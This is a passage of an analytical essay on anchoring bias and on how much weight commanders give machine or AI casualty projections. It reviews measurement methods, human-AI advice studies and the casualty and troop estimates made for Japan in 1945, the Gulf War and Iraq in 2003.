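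This explanation fits a usually accurate simulation better than any other explanation does, though it cannot account for the influence of numbers that people know to be meaningless, such as the one on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. The commander should move a long way toward 120, and most of that movement is sound use of information. The pull should grow as the program's record improves, and disappear if the commander learns that the 120 is a placeholder someone forgot to replace. The commander's likely mistake is to assume that a program with a good record on ordinary crossings will be as accurate on a mined one.

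A hint also seems more informative when it is precise. In 2008, Janiszewski and Uy reported five studies in which people adjusted less from precise anchors than from round ones, so a projection of 1,037 casualties may pull later estimates more strongly than one of 1,000. Readers may assume that 1,037 was calculated and 1,000 was a guess. People may also adjust in smaller steps from a precise number. For example, three steps of 100 lead from 1,000 to 1,300, but three steps of 10 lead from 1,037 only to 1,067.

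It is fair to take precision as a sign of care when a person chooses how far to round, but software prints every digit whether or not it is meaningful. If 1,037 is the average of many simulated battles and has a standard error of 40, its last two digits are noise. A program's good record does not justify giving the precise figure extra weight either, because a program that is usually right to within a fifth could be off by about 200. Rounding to 1,000 would change the projection by less than 4 percent and might make the commander more willing to depart from it, though this effect is extrapolated from research that has mostly concerned prices.

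### Thinking until it no longer pays

Lieder argues that stopping early can be a sensible use of limited time. In this model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more probable than the old one. With enough steps, the starting point would stop mattering, but each step takes time. The best number of steps minimises the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time spent, and it is usually small enough to leave the estimate too close to the anchor.

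Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by penalizing people for taking time and for making mistakes. Online participants said whether a passenger's bus would leave before or after a given time, the anchor, and then predicted when it would leave. They moved 44 percent of the way from the anchor to the correct answer when they lost points only for errors, and 25 percent when they lost points only for time. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because nobody could know exactly when a given bus would leave, but that does not explain why the penalties made a difference.

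Rewarding people for accuracy has usually failed to reduce anchoring on numbers that an experimenter provides, as when Wilson and colleagues offered a dinner as the reward. To explain this, Lieder draws on experiments by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, in which incentives increased adjustment only when people knew which way to adjust. Röseler and colleagues object that the bus task differs so much from ordinary anchoring experiments that its results may not show anchoring.

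A numerical example shows what the model predicts for an accurate source. Suppose each round of thought halves the remaining error, and a round is worth the time only if it reduces the error by more than 20 casualties. A commander who expects an untested program to be wrong by 100 would reduce the error by 50 in the first round and 25 in the second. A third round would reduce it by only 12.5, so the commander stops after two. With the reliable program, the commander expects an error of only 30. The first round would reduce that by 15, so the commander accepts the program's estimate of 120 unchanged.

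Over many projections, this policy saves time with little loss of accuracy. It fails when a usually reliable program has left out something important, because the commander gives that projection no more thought than the others. A commander who recognises the minefield as a reason to expect a larger error should therefore think for longer, and so should one who considers errors more serious.

### Reluctance to make a large correction

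Lewis and colleagues suggest that people also avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Several of their experiments used anchors from a usually accurate source. Participants saw an expert prediction of the total points in a basketball game, taken from betting markets, and then made their own. The last digit of their phone number determined how far their prediction could be from the expert's. In one study with 1,165 people, 44 percent of those with a limit of 6 points moved by at least 6, compared with 57 percent of those with a limit of 15. The limits carried no information about the score, and the payment rules gave people with the lower limit more reason to move the full 6 points.

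The experiment shows that an arbitrary limit can change how far people depart from a good prediction, but it doesn't show that they departed too little. Betting markets are hard to beat, so staying closer to their predictions may well have made people more accurate. The danger for a commander is the rare case that calls for a large correction. If the planning software lets users change a projection of 120 by at most 25 percent, 150 is the highest figure available and may feel extreme. If it lets them double the projection, 150 looks like a modest change, and the commander may find it easier to go to 200.

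## Measuring the pull and telling error from sound use of advice

Researchers measure a number's influence mainly by comparing the estimates of groups who saw different numbers, or by tracking how far one person's estimate moves after they see a number. Either method shows the size of the shift, but not how much of it was a mistake.

### The anchoring index

The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates of a high-anchor and a low-anchor group, divided by the difference between the anchors. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, it was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors were.

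In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first have a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor. The group's answers supply the anchors, as described earlier, and a common scale. Researchers cannot average an error in metres with an error in numbers of people, but they can convert each anchored estimate to its percentile in the calibration group and then pool the percentiles.

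The index describes groups, and attempts to score individuals have produced poor results. For *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (2024), Röseler, Weber and colleagues collected more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tasks gave scores with very low reliability, and that the few reliable scores may not have measured anchoring. An army that used such tests to certify officers as resistant to anchoring would probably certify different officers if it repeated the tests a month later.

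The correct index for the wheel is 0 because the number was random, but a machine estimate has no such obvious benchmark. Suppose one group of officers sees a projection of 800 casualties, another sees 2,000, and their median estimates differ by 600. The index is 600/1,200, or 0.5. If the projections come from a program with a good record, part of that 0.5 reflects sensible use of the projections, but the index doesn't measure how much.

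### Weight of advice

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a commander first estimates 2,000 casualties, then sees a machine estimate of 800 and settles on 1,100. The weight on the machine's estimate is (1,100 − 2,000) / (800 − 2,000), or 0.75. A commander who ignored the machine would score 0, and one who copied it would score 1.

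The measure is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero. If the commander starts at 820, sees 800 and ends at 780, the weight is 2, although the estimate has moved by only 40. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide how strongly people reacted. They also describe an alternative that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. A commander who reacts to the 800 by raising the estimate from 2,000 to 2,600 has a weight of −0.5, but scores 600 / (600 + 1,800), or 0.25, on the alternative, the same as a commander who moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

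The mean weight given to advice can also hide how individuals responded. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) report that mean weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, and they model each response as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten officers who each move 30 percent of the way to the machine's estimate, or from seven who ignore it and three who copy it. In the second case, the three who copied the estimate may not have checked it at all.

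### Why the order of the estimates matters

To calculate a weight of advice, researchers need the person's own estimate, so they ask for it before showing the advice. That estimate can then act as a competing anchor. A commander who writes down 2,000, sees 800 and finishes at 1,700 has a weight of only 0.25. The low weight could reflect sound doubts about the machine or anchoring on the 2,000. It doesn't show that the commander would have resisted the 800 if it had been on the first page of the brief.

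If people blend their own impression with a number in fixed proportions, the anchoring index equals the weight they give the number. On that assumption, people in the wheel experiment gave a weight of 0.36 to a random number they saw first, which is more than the 0.2 to 0.3 that people commonly give to real advice they see second. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose.

In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 participants in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group saw the model's forecast before entering their own and could depart from it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with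 18.66 for a group that did not see the model's forecasts. Seeing the model's forecast first therefore cut the distance by 56 percent. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on the model, and add that this helped them by preventing very large errors.

Seeing advice first can also push people away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found in five studies that people who received advice before forming an opinion gave fewer estimates close to it than people who had made their own estimate first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, and half received the advice before the photograph. The advice was the median guess of an earlier group, so it was usually reasonable. Those who got it first had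 less confidence in it and adjusted away from it. In the other, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was extreme, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw extreme advice first stayed too close to it.

Seeing the advice before making an estimate, rather than after, can change the result in either direction, depending on how plausible the advice is, and there is no standard correction for converting results from one order to the other. An experiment on commanders would need one group that sees the machine's estimate first, one that writes down its own estimate before seeing the machine's, and one that never sees the machine's estimate. It would also need to vary the machine's number.

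### The best weight on the machine

Deciding whether 0.75 is too much requires a benchmark. Suppose the commander's and the machine's errors both average zero over many cases and are independent, so that knowing one error gives no clue to the other. Let H be the variance of the commander's errors, M the variance of the machine's, and w the weight on the machine. The variance of the blended estimate is then

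w²M + (1 − w)²H

To find the weight that makes this smallest, set its derivative with respect to w to zero. That gives 2wM = 2(1 − w)H, and so

w = H / (H + M)

The best weight on the machine's estimate is the commander's variance divided by the sum of the commander's and the machine's variances. This weight rises as the commander becomes less accurate.

If the commander's errors have a standard deviation of 600 casualties and the machine's have one of 300, the variances are 360,000 and 90,000. The best weight for the machine's estimate is then 360,000 / 450,000, or 0.8. With that weight, the best blend of the commander's 2,000 and the machine's 800 is 1,040. The commander who settled on 1,100 gave the machine's estimate a weight of 0.75, which is slightly too little.

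In the river-crossing example, a commander who would have estimated 300 unaided saw the machine's estimate of 120 and settled on 170. The weight of advice was almost the same, at 0.72, but it was a serious error there because the machine's estimate should have received only a third of the weight. Judging whether a weight of advice is excessive requires an estimate of how accurate the commander and the machine each are.

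Small departures from the best weight increase the blended estimate's error only slightly. The table shows the standard deviation of that error for several weights, first when the two original estimates have independent errors and then when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Weight on the machine | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 430 | 471 |
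| 0.5 | 335 | 397 |
| 0.75 | 270 | 327 |
| 0.8 | 268 | 317 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 |

If the errors are independent, the difference between weights of 0.75 and 0.8 is two casualties. A weight of 0.3, at the upper end of what people commonly give advice, is much less accurate than copying the machine's estimate. Weighting the two estimates equally is also less accurate than copying, though it may feel more cautious.

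If the machine's estimates run 600 too low on average and nobody corrects them, the square of that bias adds to their variance, and the best weight to give them drops from 0.8 to 0.44. A staff that knew about the bias would do better to add 600 to each estimate and keep the weight at 0.8.

### Correlated errors and private knowledge

A commander and a simulation that both rely on the same intelligence report will tend to be wrong together. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the machine becomes

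w = (H − r√(HM)) / (H + M − 2r√(HM))

With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is exactly 1. The commander's estimate then adds nothing to the machine's, and the right-hand column of the table shows the error falling steadily until reliance is full. If the commander's errors instead had a standard deviation of 300 and the machine's 600, the same correlation would make the best weight 0. Correlation shifts the best weight towards the more accurate source, and a commander who overlooks it will be too confident in the blended estimate. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat the information an AI adds to what the person already knows as one of two main forces that determine whether its help improves a decision.

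Private knowledge is a reason to give the machine's estimate less weight, since the commander has information that is missing from the machine's data. No single weight is therefore right for every case. Suppose a machine estimates 800 casualties for each of two crossings, and the commander's own estimate is 1,200 for both. At the first crossing, the extra 400 reflects a minefield missing from the machine's data. At the second, it is only a hunch. A commander who always gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.75 will settle on 900 both times. If the mines would cause about 400 casualties and the machine's estimates are otherwise right, the commander has adjusted too little at the first crossing, ending about 300 too low, and too much at the second, ending 100 too high.

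In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) report an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used, without revealing how it worked, reduced error by 25 percent. A third experiment reduced error by 34 percent by discouraging averaging and asking people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information.

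That suggests a headquarters should ask what the simulation left out before deciding how far to trust it. The participants, though, were predicting product demand and could get a clear list of the algorithm's inputs, whereas a combat simulation has thousands of inputs, many of them guesses.

### Rastogi's experiments and Collins's objection

The dispute over what counts as error is clearest in the pass-or-fail experiments that Collins criticises. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, define anchoring mathematically. In their model, a person should multiply the odds from their own evidence by the odds from the AI's prediction. Someone who anchors first raises the AI's odds to a power greater than 1, for instance treating odds of 3 to 1 as if they were 9 to 1.

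The experiments counted how often workers agreed with the AI. This does not measure that power, because agreement also depends on how accurate the workers believe the AI to be. Rastogi and colleagues had told them it was right 85 percent of the time, which implies odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of any prediction. If a worker's own reading of a student's record favours the opposite answer by 3 to 1, combining the two leaves odds of 1.9 to 1 for the AI, so the worker should follow it. On the cases in the first experiment's test, the AI was right only 58.3 percent of the time, or odds of 1.4 to 1, so the same worker should have overruled it. A worker who reasoned perfectly from the stated accuracy would therefore have followed many wrong predictions and looked anchored.

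In that experiment, 47 workers each judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. On the eight cases where the researchers had reversed the AI's prediction, workers disagreed with it 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time helps people move away from an anchor. The evidence is thin, since the confidence interval for the effect only just excluded zero. The answers were also pass or fail, so they can't show how far a worker moved from an anchor. Collins points out that the workers may simply have deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to, without adjusting from anything. Such deference is closer to automation bias than to anchoring on a number.

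In the second experiment, 479 workers could see three facts that the researchers had left out of the model's training, such as how many hours a student studied each week. Workers without the AI were right 61.9 percent of the time, and the AI was right 60 percent of the time. Four groups that had the AI's help, with different time limits, scored between 61.0 and 61.9 percent. The help had large effects that cancelled out. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, unaided workers were right 61.8 percent of the time, while three of the aided groups were right only 36 to 38 percent of the time. The fourth group, which got extra time on low-confidence cases and also saw the AI's confidence level, reached 43.8 percent. Extra time without the confidence level made almost no difference. Aided workers made up the loss on cases where the AI was right.

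Collins argues that workers could have avoided any loss on the first kind of case only by ignoring the AI altogether, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told. Conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

The objection to the label is right, because these experiments don't establish whether the information workers had justified the weight they gave the AI. To find out, researchers would have to tell another group the true accuracy and see whether its members relied on the AI less. In a headquarters, the reason officers follow a poor projection affects the remedy. If a supplier overstated the projection's accuracy, the staff should correct that claim. Training the officers to resist anchors would leave the false claim in place and could make them reject good projections too.

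### Do people usually adjust too much?

Collins makes the broader claim that people usually move too far from a model's number, based partly on a reanalysis of the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In that study, some participants chose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's with limited changes. Among those who chose the model, people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the untouched model, but people who could overrule any 10 of its 20 forecasts did worse than it did.

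These participants chose their own method, and those who chose the model may have differed from the rest. About three quarters chose it when they could alter its forecasts, against 32 percent when they could not. Dietvorst and colleagues' third study is a better test because it randomly assigned 818 online participants to a method for their first ten forecasts. People who could change the model's forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than the model alone, while the errors of people limited to changes of 10 percentiles did not differ reliably from the model's. In a second round participants chose their own method, and the average errors were 18.2 percentiles for the model alone, 17.9 with limited changes, 20.3 with free changes and 24.5 for people who used only their own forecasts.

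People can see a machine's number first, end up much closer to it than they would have been unaided, and still move too far from it. Collins is right about this task. But the participants had no private knowledge to contribute, because the model used the same nine facts about each student that they had. Their errors probably also overlapped with the model's. If the errors had been independent, the second-round figures would imply a best weight on the model of roughly 0.64, and any blend that gave the model at least 30 percent of the weight should have beaten the model alone. In fact, unrestricted adjustments made the forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not, as when a commander knows about a minefield.

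Collins also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better than the people, but beat both by 0.46 where the people were better.

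Two tasks from one of the experiments show the reason for the split. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. For every 100 reviews, people must have changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Departing from the AI's answers produced a net gain of 17 correct answers per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

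The hotel-review result fits Collins's claim, but the bird result does not. Even the hotel-review result doesn't show whether people overruled the AI too often or only in the wrong cases. About 85 percent of the results in the meta-analysis come from choices among fixed options, so they provide little evidence about how far people move from a number. Vaccaro and colleagues mention both excessive and insufficient reliance as explanations for the losses.

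Evidence on numerical advice is more directly relevant and mostly supports Collins, at least when people make their own estimate first. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) summarises earlier research as showing that people often discount advice and would be more accurate if they gave it more weight. Professionals who work with AI tend to give advice more weight when this is measured, around half in the case of the pathologists.

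A newer experiment with professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), separates the reasons for underuse. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The study's original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the missing gain to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they did not allow for the overlap between the two.

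*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a later study of fact-checking, found that people respond too weakly to confident AI predictions, mainly because they are overconfident in their own information and less because they distrust the AI. If the errors in casualty estimates have a standard deviation of 300 for the machine and 600 for the commander, the best-weight formula gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8. A commander who believes both figures are 300 will think 0.5 is right. Telling the commander more about the machine's accuracy would not correct that mistake. Correcting it would take a record of the commander's own past estimates, and few commanders have made enough casualty estimates to have one.

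## Casualty and force estimates in past war decisions

Few commanders leave a long record of casualty estimates, but staffs have sometimes recorded their figures before the fighting and kept the papers. The planned invasion of Japan in 1945, the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 are among the best-documented cases. The presidents, chiefs of staff and planners involved did not see estimates from an AI, although many of the 1991 figures came from computer simulations.

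An estimate can stay nearly unchanged for months for reasons other than anchoring. The planners may have received no new intelligence, or kept using a good precedent. A superior may have made clear which answer was welcome, or an officer may have deliberately overstated or understated the number. Knowing when each person saw each figure, and what they had learned by then, helps distinguish between these causes.

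### The invasion of Japan, 1945

American plans called for landings on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November 1945, and near Tokyo the following March. On 14 June, Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told the service chiefs that Truman wanted an estimate of the killed and wounded and meant to choose the course that would lose the fewest American lives. *The Final Months of the War With Japan*, a CIA history by Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the agency's analysis directorate, traces what happened to that estimate.

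The next day, the Joint War Plans Committee made an "educated guess" that taking southern Kyushu and then the Tokyo Plain would result in 193,500 casualties, and that taking northwestern Kyushu as well would raise the total to 220,000. Subtracting one scenario from another gives about 106,000 for southern Kyushu alone. On 16 June, the Joint Planning Staff deleted the table of estimates before sending the paper to the Joint Chiefs. To replace it, the Army's director of operations had his staff collect figures for American losses in earlier campaigns, including 31,000 on Luzon in the Philippines and 41,700 on and around Okinawa.

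Meanwhile General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the landing, for his planning figure. MacArthur's staff projected 50,800 battle casualties in the first 30 days and 105,050 in the first 90. Marshall cabled again, stressed Truman's concern about casualties, and asked whether these were real forecasts or figures for planning medical care. MacArthur answered that they were cautious logistical estimates and that actual losses would probably be far lower, but he gave no other number. An officer anchored on 105,050 would have stayed near it. The CIA history mentions no new intelligence that would explain why MacArthur backed away from the figure, and pressure from Washington explains it better. Marshall's question may still have been sincere, since medical planners often overestimate on purpose.

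Truman met his advisers on 18 June. Brigadier General McFarland recorded in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* that Marshall, reading from a paper, said it was wrong to give any estimate in numbers because losses in the Pacific had varied so much. Marshall nevertheless argued that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should be no higher than on Luzon. MacArthur's staff had estimated that casualties in those 30 days would be about 60 percent above Luzon's 31,000. The staff of Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, had estimated 49,000, also about 60 percent higher.

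Leahy objected that the fighting would resemble that on Okinawa, where the troops had lost 35 percent, and asked how many men would go to Kyushu. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, expected casualties to fall between those of Luzon and Okinawa, because Okinawa had allowed only a frontal attack, while on Kyushu the Army could land in three places and had room to manoeuvre. Marshall gave the number of troops as 766,700. McFarland did not record anyone multiplying this number by 35 percent, which would have given about 268,000 casualties.

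The advisers were arguing about which battle to use as a precedent, but the estimate depended as much on how they scaled that battle's casualties to Kyushu. In his diary that day, Leahy wrote that Marshall expected no more than 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops. That rate, 33 percent, was close to Leahy's own, but it was applied to a quarter as many men. The advisers could also have scaled by the number of defenders. The paper Marshall read gave one American casualty for every five Japanese killed or captured on Luzon, and one for every two on Okinawa. If the Americans had to kill or capture all 350,000 Japanese troops they expected on Kyushu, those ratios would mean 70,000 and 175,000 American casualties. Luzon was therefore a defensible precedent, but its total of 31,000 casualties was a poor guide to the whole campaign. Marshall's paper used that total only for the first month,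 a limit that a listener could easily have missed.

There is little sign that the Luzon figure anchored Truman. Before the meeting, the Army's director of operations had described Truman as very much disturbed by the losses on Okinawa, and at the end of it Truman said he had hoped to prevent "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other". He approved the Kyushu landing and left the decision on Tokyo for later. The estimates may have had little influence on that choice. The Joint Chiefs had already issued the directive for Kyushu on 25 May, and a senior Navy planner complained privately that it was late in the day to be making decisions.

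The estimate of Japanese strength is a better candidate for anchoring. In mid-1944, American intelligence projected that Japan would have six combat divisions on Kyushu by the time of the invasion. A year later, Marshall still gave Truman the associated forecast of 350,000 men. By then, analysts had raised their count of troops already on the island from 246,000 on 12 May to 300,000 on 16 June, a pace that would have taken the total past 500,000 by November. They nevertheless took the discovery of two army headquarters there as support for the old projection, because each would normally command three divisions.

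Marshall and the planners expected the build-up to slow because they believed that American ships and aircraft would soon cut off reinforcements. When intercepted messages showed otherwise, the intelligence staffs quickly raised their figures, to 534,000 by 2 August and 600,000 soon afterwards. Documents captured after the war put the true number at 900,000. The estimates were too low throughout, as anchoring would predict, but the analysts also left out divisions until they could confirm them, which alone would have made the count lag.

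MacArthur, by contrast, rejected the new count altogether. When Marshall asked in August about landing somewhere less well defended, MacArthur replied that he did not believe the reports and that intelligence had wrongly predicted such build-ups before every one of his operations. But according to the CIA history, when estimates based on intercepted messages had been wrong, they had usually been too low. An anchored person would typically have moved part of the way toward the new evidence. MacArthur wanted the operation to go ahead, and that is enough to explain his answer.

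Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that planners were allowing for higher casualties as the invasion approached, and that the Pentagon expected to need 900,000 replacement troops. An army also replaces men who fall ill or go home, so this figure is not a casualty estimate. MacEachin found no revised casualty estimate that took account of the larger Japanese force. The Joint Chiefs were about to discuss alternatives to Kyushu when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. Japan surrendered within days, so nobody can compare the casualty estimates with an actual result.

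### The Gulf War, 1991

In July 1990, shortly before Iraq invaded Kuwait, US Central Command rehearsed a war with Iraq in a computer-assisted exercise. Its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, kept running the model through the autumn. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, reports that one run projected up to 10,000 Americans killed and 35,000 wounded, and that a second projected 30,000 casualties in the first 20 days. In early September, *U.S. News & World Report* made public an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), this range became an unofficial benchmark for the debate that followed.

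| Date | Forecaster | American casualties | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as reported in the press | 20,000–30,000 | Reportedly computer models |
| November 1990 | Barry Posen, political scientist | 4,000–10,000 | Loss rates from Normandy and two Arab-Israeli wars |
| December 1990 | Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | 3,000–16,000 | Combat model |
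| December 1990 | Central Command medical staff | 20,000, including 7,000 killed | Not published |
| December 1990 | Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel | At most 2,000 | Model based on past battles |
| January 1991 | Trevor Dupuy | 3,337 | Same model, for a war of 30 to 42 days |
| January 1991 | John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Fewer than 1,000 killed | Comparison of the two armies' quality |
| February 1991 | Army Personnel Command | 20,000 in the first five days | Not published |

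The actual number of casualties was 519, including 102 killed, by the Pentagon count that Anderson uses. The February figure was therefore more than 38 times the actual number, and Dupuy's January forecast was about six times the actual number. Anderson notes that Dupuy's forecast falls to 540 if scaled down to a five-day war, but in January nobody knew that the ground fighting would last only 100 hours.

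The official figures hardly moved while the situation changed a great deal, which is consistent with anchoring on the first figure. The September range very likely assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. By December, the plan was a flanking attack by two corps with more Marines, and by mid-February aircraft had been bombing the Iraqi army for four weeks, but the number was still 20,000.

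Shared methods could have produced the same result. The loss-rate table in a 1987 Army manual set battle losses for a division attacking a fortified zone at 6.3 percent of strength on the first day and 3.2 percent on each day after that. At those rates, a division would lose 6.3 + 4 × 3.2, or 19.1 percent, in five days, and a force of 105,000 in contact with the enemy would lose about 20,000. Nobody has shown that Personnel Command did this calculation, but an office that did it would have arrived at 20,000 without seeing the September estimate. The repeated figures also covered different periods, so they agree less closely than they seem to.

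Caution is another explanation. Providing too few hospital beds does more harm than providing too many. If a missing bed does ten times as much harm as an empty one, a medical planner should provide enough beds to have a 10/11, or about 91 percent, chance of meeting the need. That number would be well above the average outcome. It is a sensible number of beds, but it becomes misleading when a commander or a reporter takes it as the expected number of casualties. Marshall had asked MacArthur to clear up this confusion in 1945.

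Forecasts from outside the government were also too high. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) found that the best published forecast missed by a factor of three and most missed by more than a factor of ten. Anchoring on the September range, which the forecasters had presumably read about, may have contributed, although Posen's and Epstein's forecasts were mostly far below it. A shared assumption about the enemy would also have pushed all the forecasts in the same direction. Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that modellers predicted the air campaign accurately but could not calculate whether Iraqi soldiers would fight or surrender; in training simulations, every enemy fought to the death.

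After the war, Epstein told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Iraqis had not resisted. Biddle disputes this, because Republican Guard units fought back and even counterattacked. He argues that Coalition losses were low because Iraqi mistakes left Iraqi forces exposed to the Coalition's new weapons, and that without those mistakes casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the forecasts. If he is right, a forecast could have been reasonable given the evidence in January 1991 and still missed by a wide margin, so the size of the error does not measure how anchored the forecaster was.

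The high figures probably influenced the plan. The Dupuy Institute writes that the Bush administration approved the two-corps flanking attack partly because it feared the casualties of a frontal attack. It also reports that a Pentagon war game on 25 August allegedly led to major changes in planning, but calls the link between that game and the published estimate circumstantial. Schwarzkopf also had his own reasons to want a different plan. He told his planners in September that he was looking for an indirect approach, and they doubted that one corps was strong enough. Even if the casualty estimate was decisive, changing the plan was a sound use of it, because a forecast of heavy losses for one plan is a good reason to look for another. Anchoring would have occurred later, if the staff had failed to lower the forecast for the better plan.

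The estimates had other consequences. The Army Reserve prepared 10,000 hospital beds and called up all or part of each of its 24 augmentation hospitals, Anderson reports. Government Executive says some American units advanced too cautiously because their models and training had misled them. Bad weather and the fear of hitting friendly troops also slowed the advance. Not every commander responded to a high estimate with caution. Major General Thomas Rhame, whose division was to break through the Iraqi line, was told to expect losses of 25 to 40 percent and still asked for another mission after the breach.

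### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

The 1991 Gulf War became a reference point for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Biddle wrote in 1996 that the American military was using it to size its forces and judge how many casualties were acceptable. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, published before the invasion, noted that outside casualty forecasts from 1990 were too high but correctly predicted a short war with far fewer American casualties than Korea or Vietnam.

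In 2003, the more important dispute was over troop numbers. Central Command's 1998 plan for invading Iraq called for roughly 400,000 troops, though some accounts put the number as high as 500,000. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reviewed the plan in late 2001, thought the force was far too large, and pressed General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, to reduce it. By the summer of 2002, leaked plans pointed to about 250,000, the number that Brookings assumed. About 150,000 American ground troops took part in the invasion in March 2003. These totals do not all count the same services, so the differences between them are approximate.

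The final force was less than half as large as the old plan called for, so if the plan was an anchor, it was a weak one. Pressure from Rumsfeld explains the direction of the change, and his preference for a small force may have become a competing anchor for the planners. But there were also good arguments for a smaller force. Iraq's army had never recovered from 1991, and in Afghanistan a few hundred Americans working with local fighters and air power had just helped overthrow the Taliban. Baghdad fell within three weeks, so the force was large enough to defeat the Iraqi army.

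On 25 February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq after the invasion would require "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". He based his estimate partly on his experience commanding peacekeepers in Bosnia. Two days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told a House committee that the estimate was far too high and that he found it hard to imagine needing more troops to keep order after the war than to win it.

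A common rule of thumb supported Shinseki's estimate. In 1995, James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, compared past operations and found that the demanding ones, such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had used about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's 25 million people, that ratio gives 500,000 personnel. A force of 300,000, one reading of "several hundred thousand", would have been 12 per 1,000. The invasion force provided about 6 per 1,000. Over the next four years, according to Williams, the United States had an average of 138,000 troops there, or 5.5 per 1,000.

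The ratio is also a precedent, and people can use it as carelessly as Luzon's 31,000. It counts police and local soldiers as well as foreign troops. If 200,000 Iraqi soldiers and police had stayed at their posts alongside 150,000 Americans, the total would have been 14 per 1,000. But much of the Iraqi army went home during the invasion, and the occupation authority formally dissolved it in May. The ratio also doesn't account for regional differences in unrest. If four million people in the Kurdish north needed almost no troops, the requirement for the rest of the country would have been 420,000.

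Among the participants' statements in the three cases, Wolfowitz's argument comes closest to showing anchoring. He used the size of the invasion force as a ceiling for the occupation force, although the number of troops needed for an occupation depends mainly on population and territory. But he also gave a substantive reason, that Iraq had no record of ethnic fighting like Bosnia's, and he had a political motive, since a larger occupation would have been harder to justify to Congress. The testimony doesn't show which of these mattered most.

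Looting and then an insurgency followed the invasion, and many critics concluded that Shinseki had been right. The evidence for the ratio is less clear. Violence fell sharply after the United States sent about 30,000 more troops in 2007, although there were still about 6 or 7 American troops per 1,000 residents. But by then Iraq had several hundred thousand soldiers and police of its own, and many Sunni tribes had changed sides.

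### Why records rarely prove anchoring

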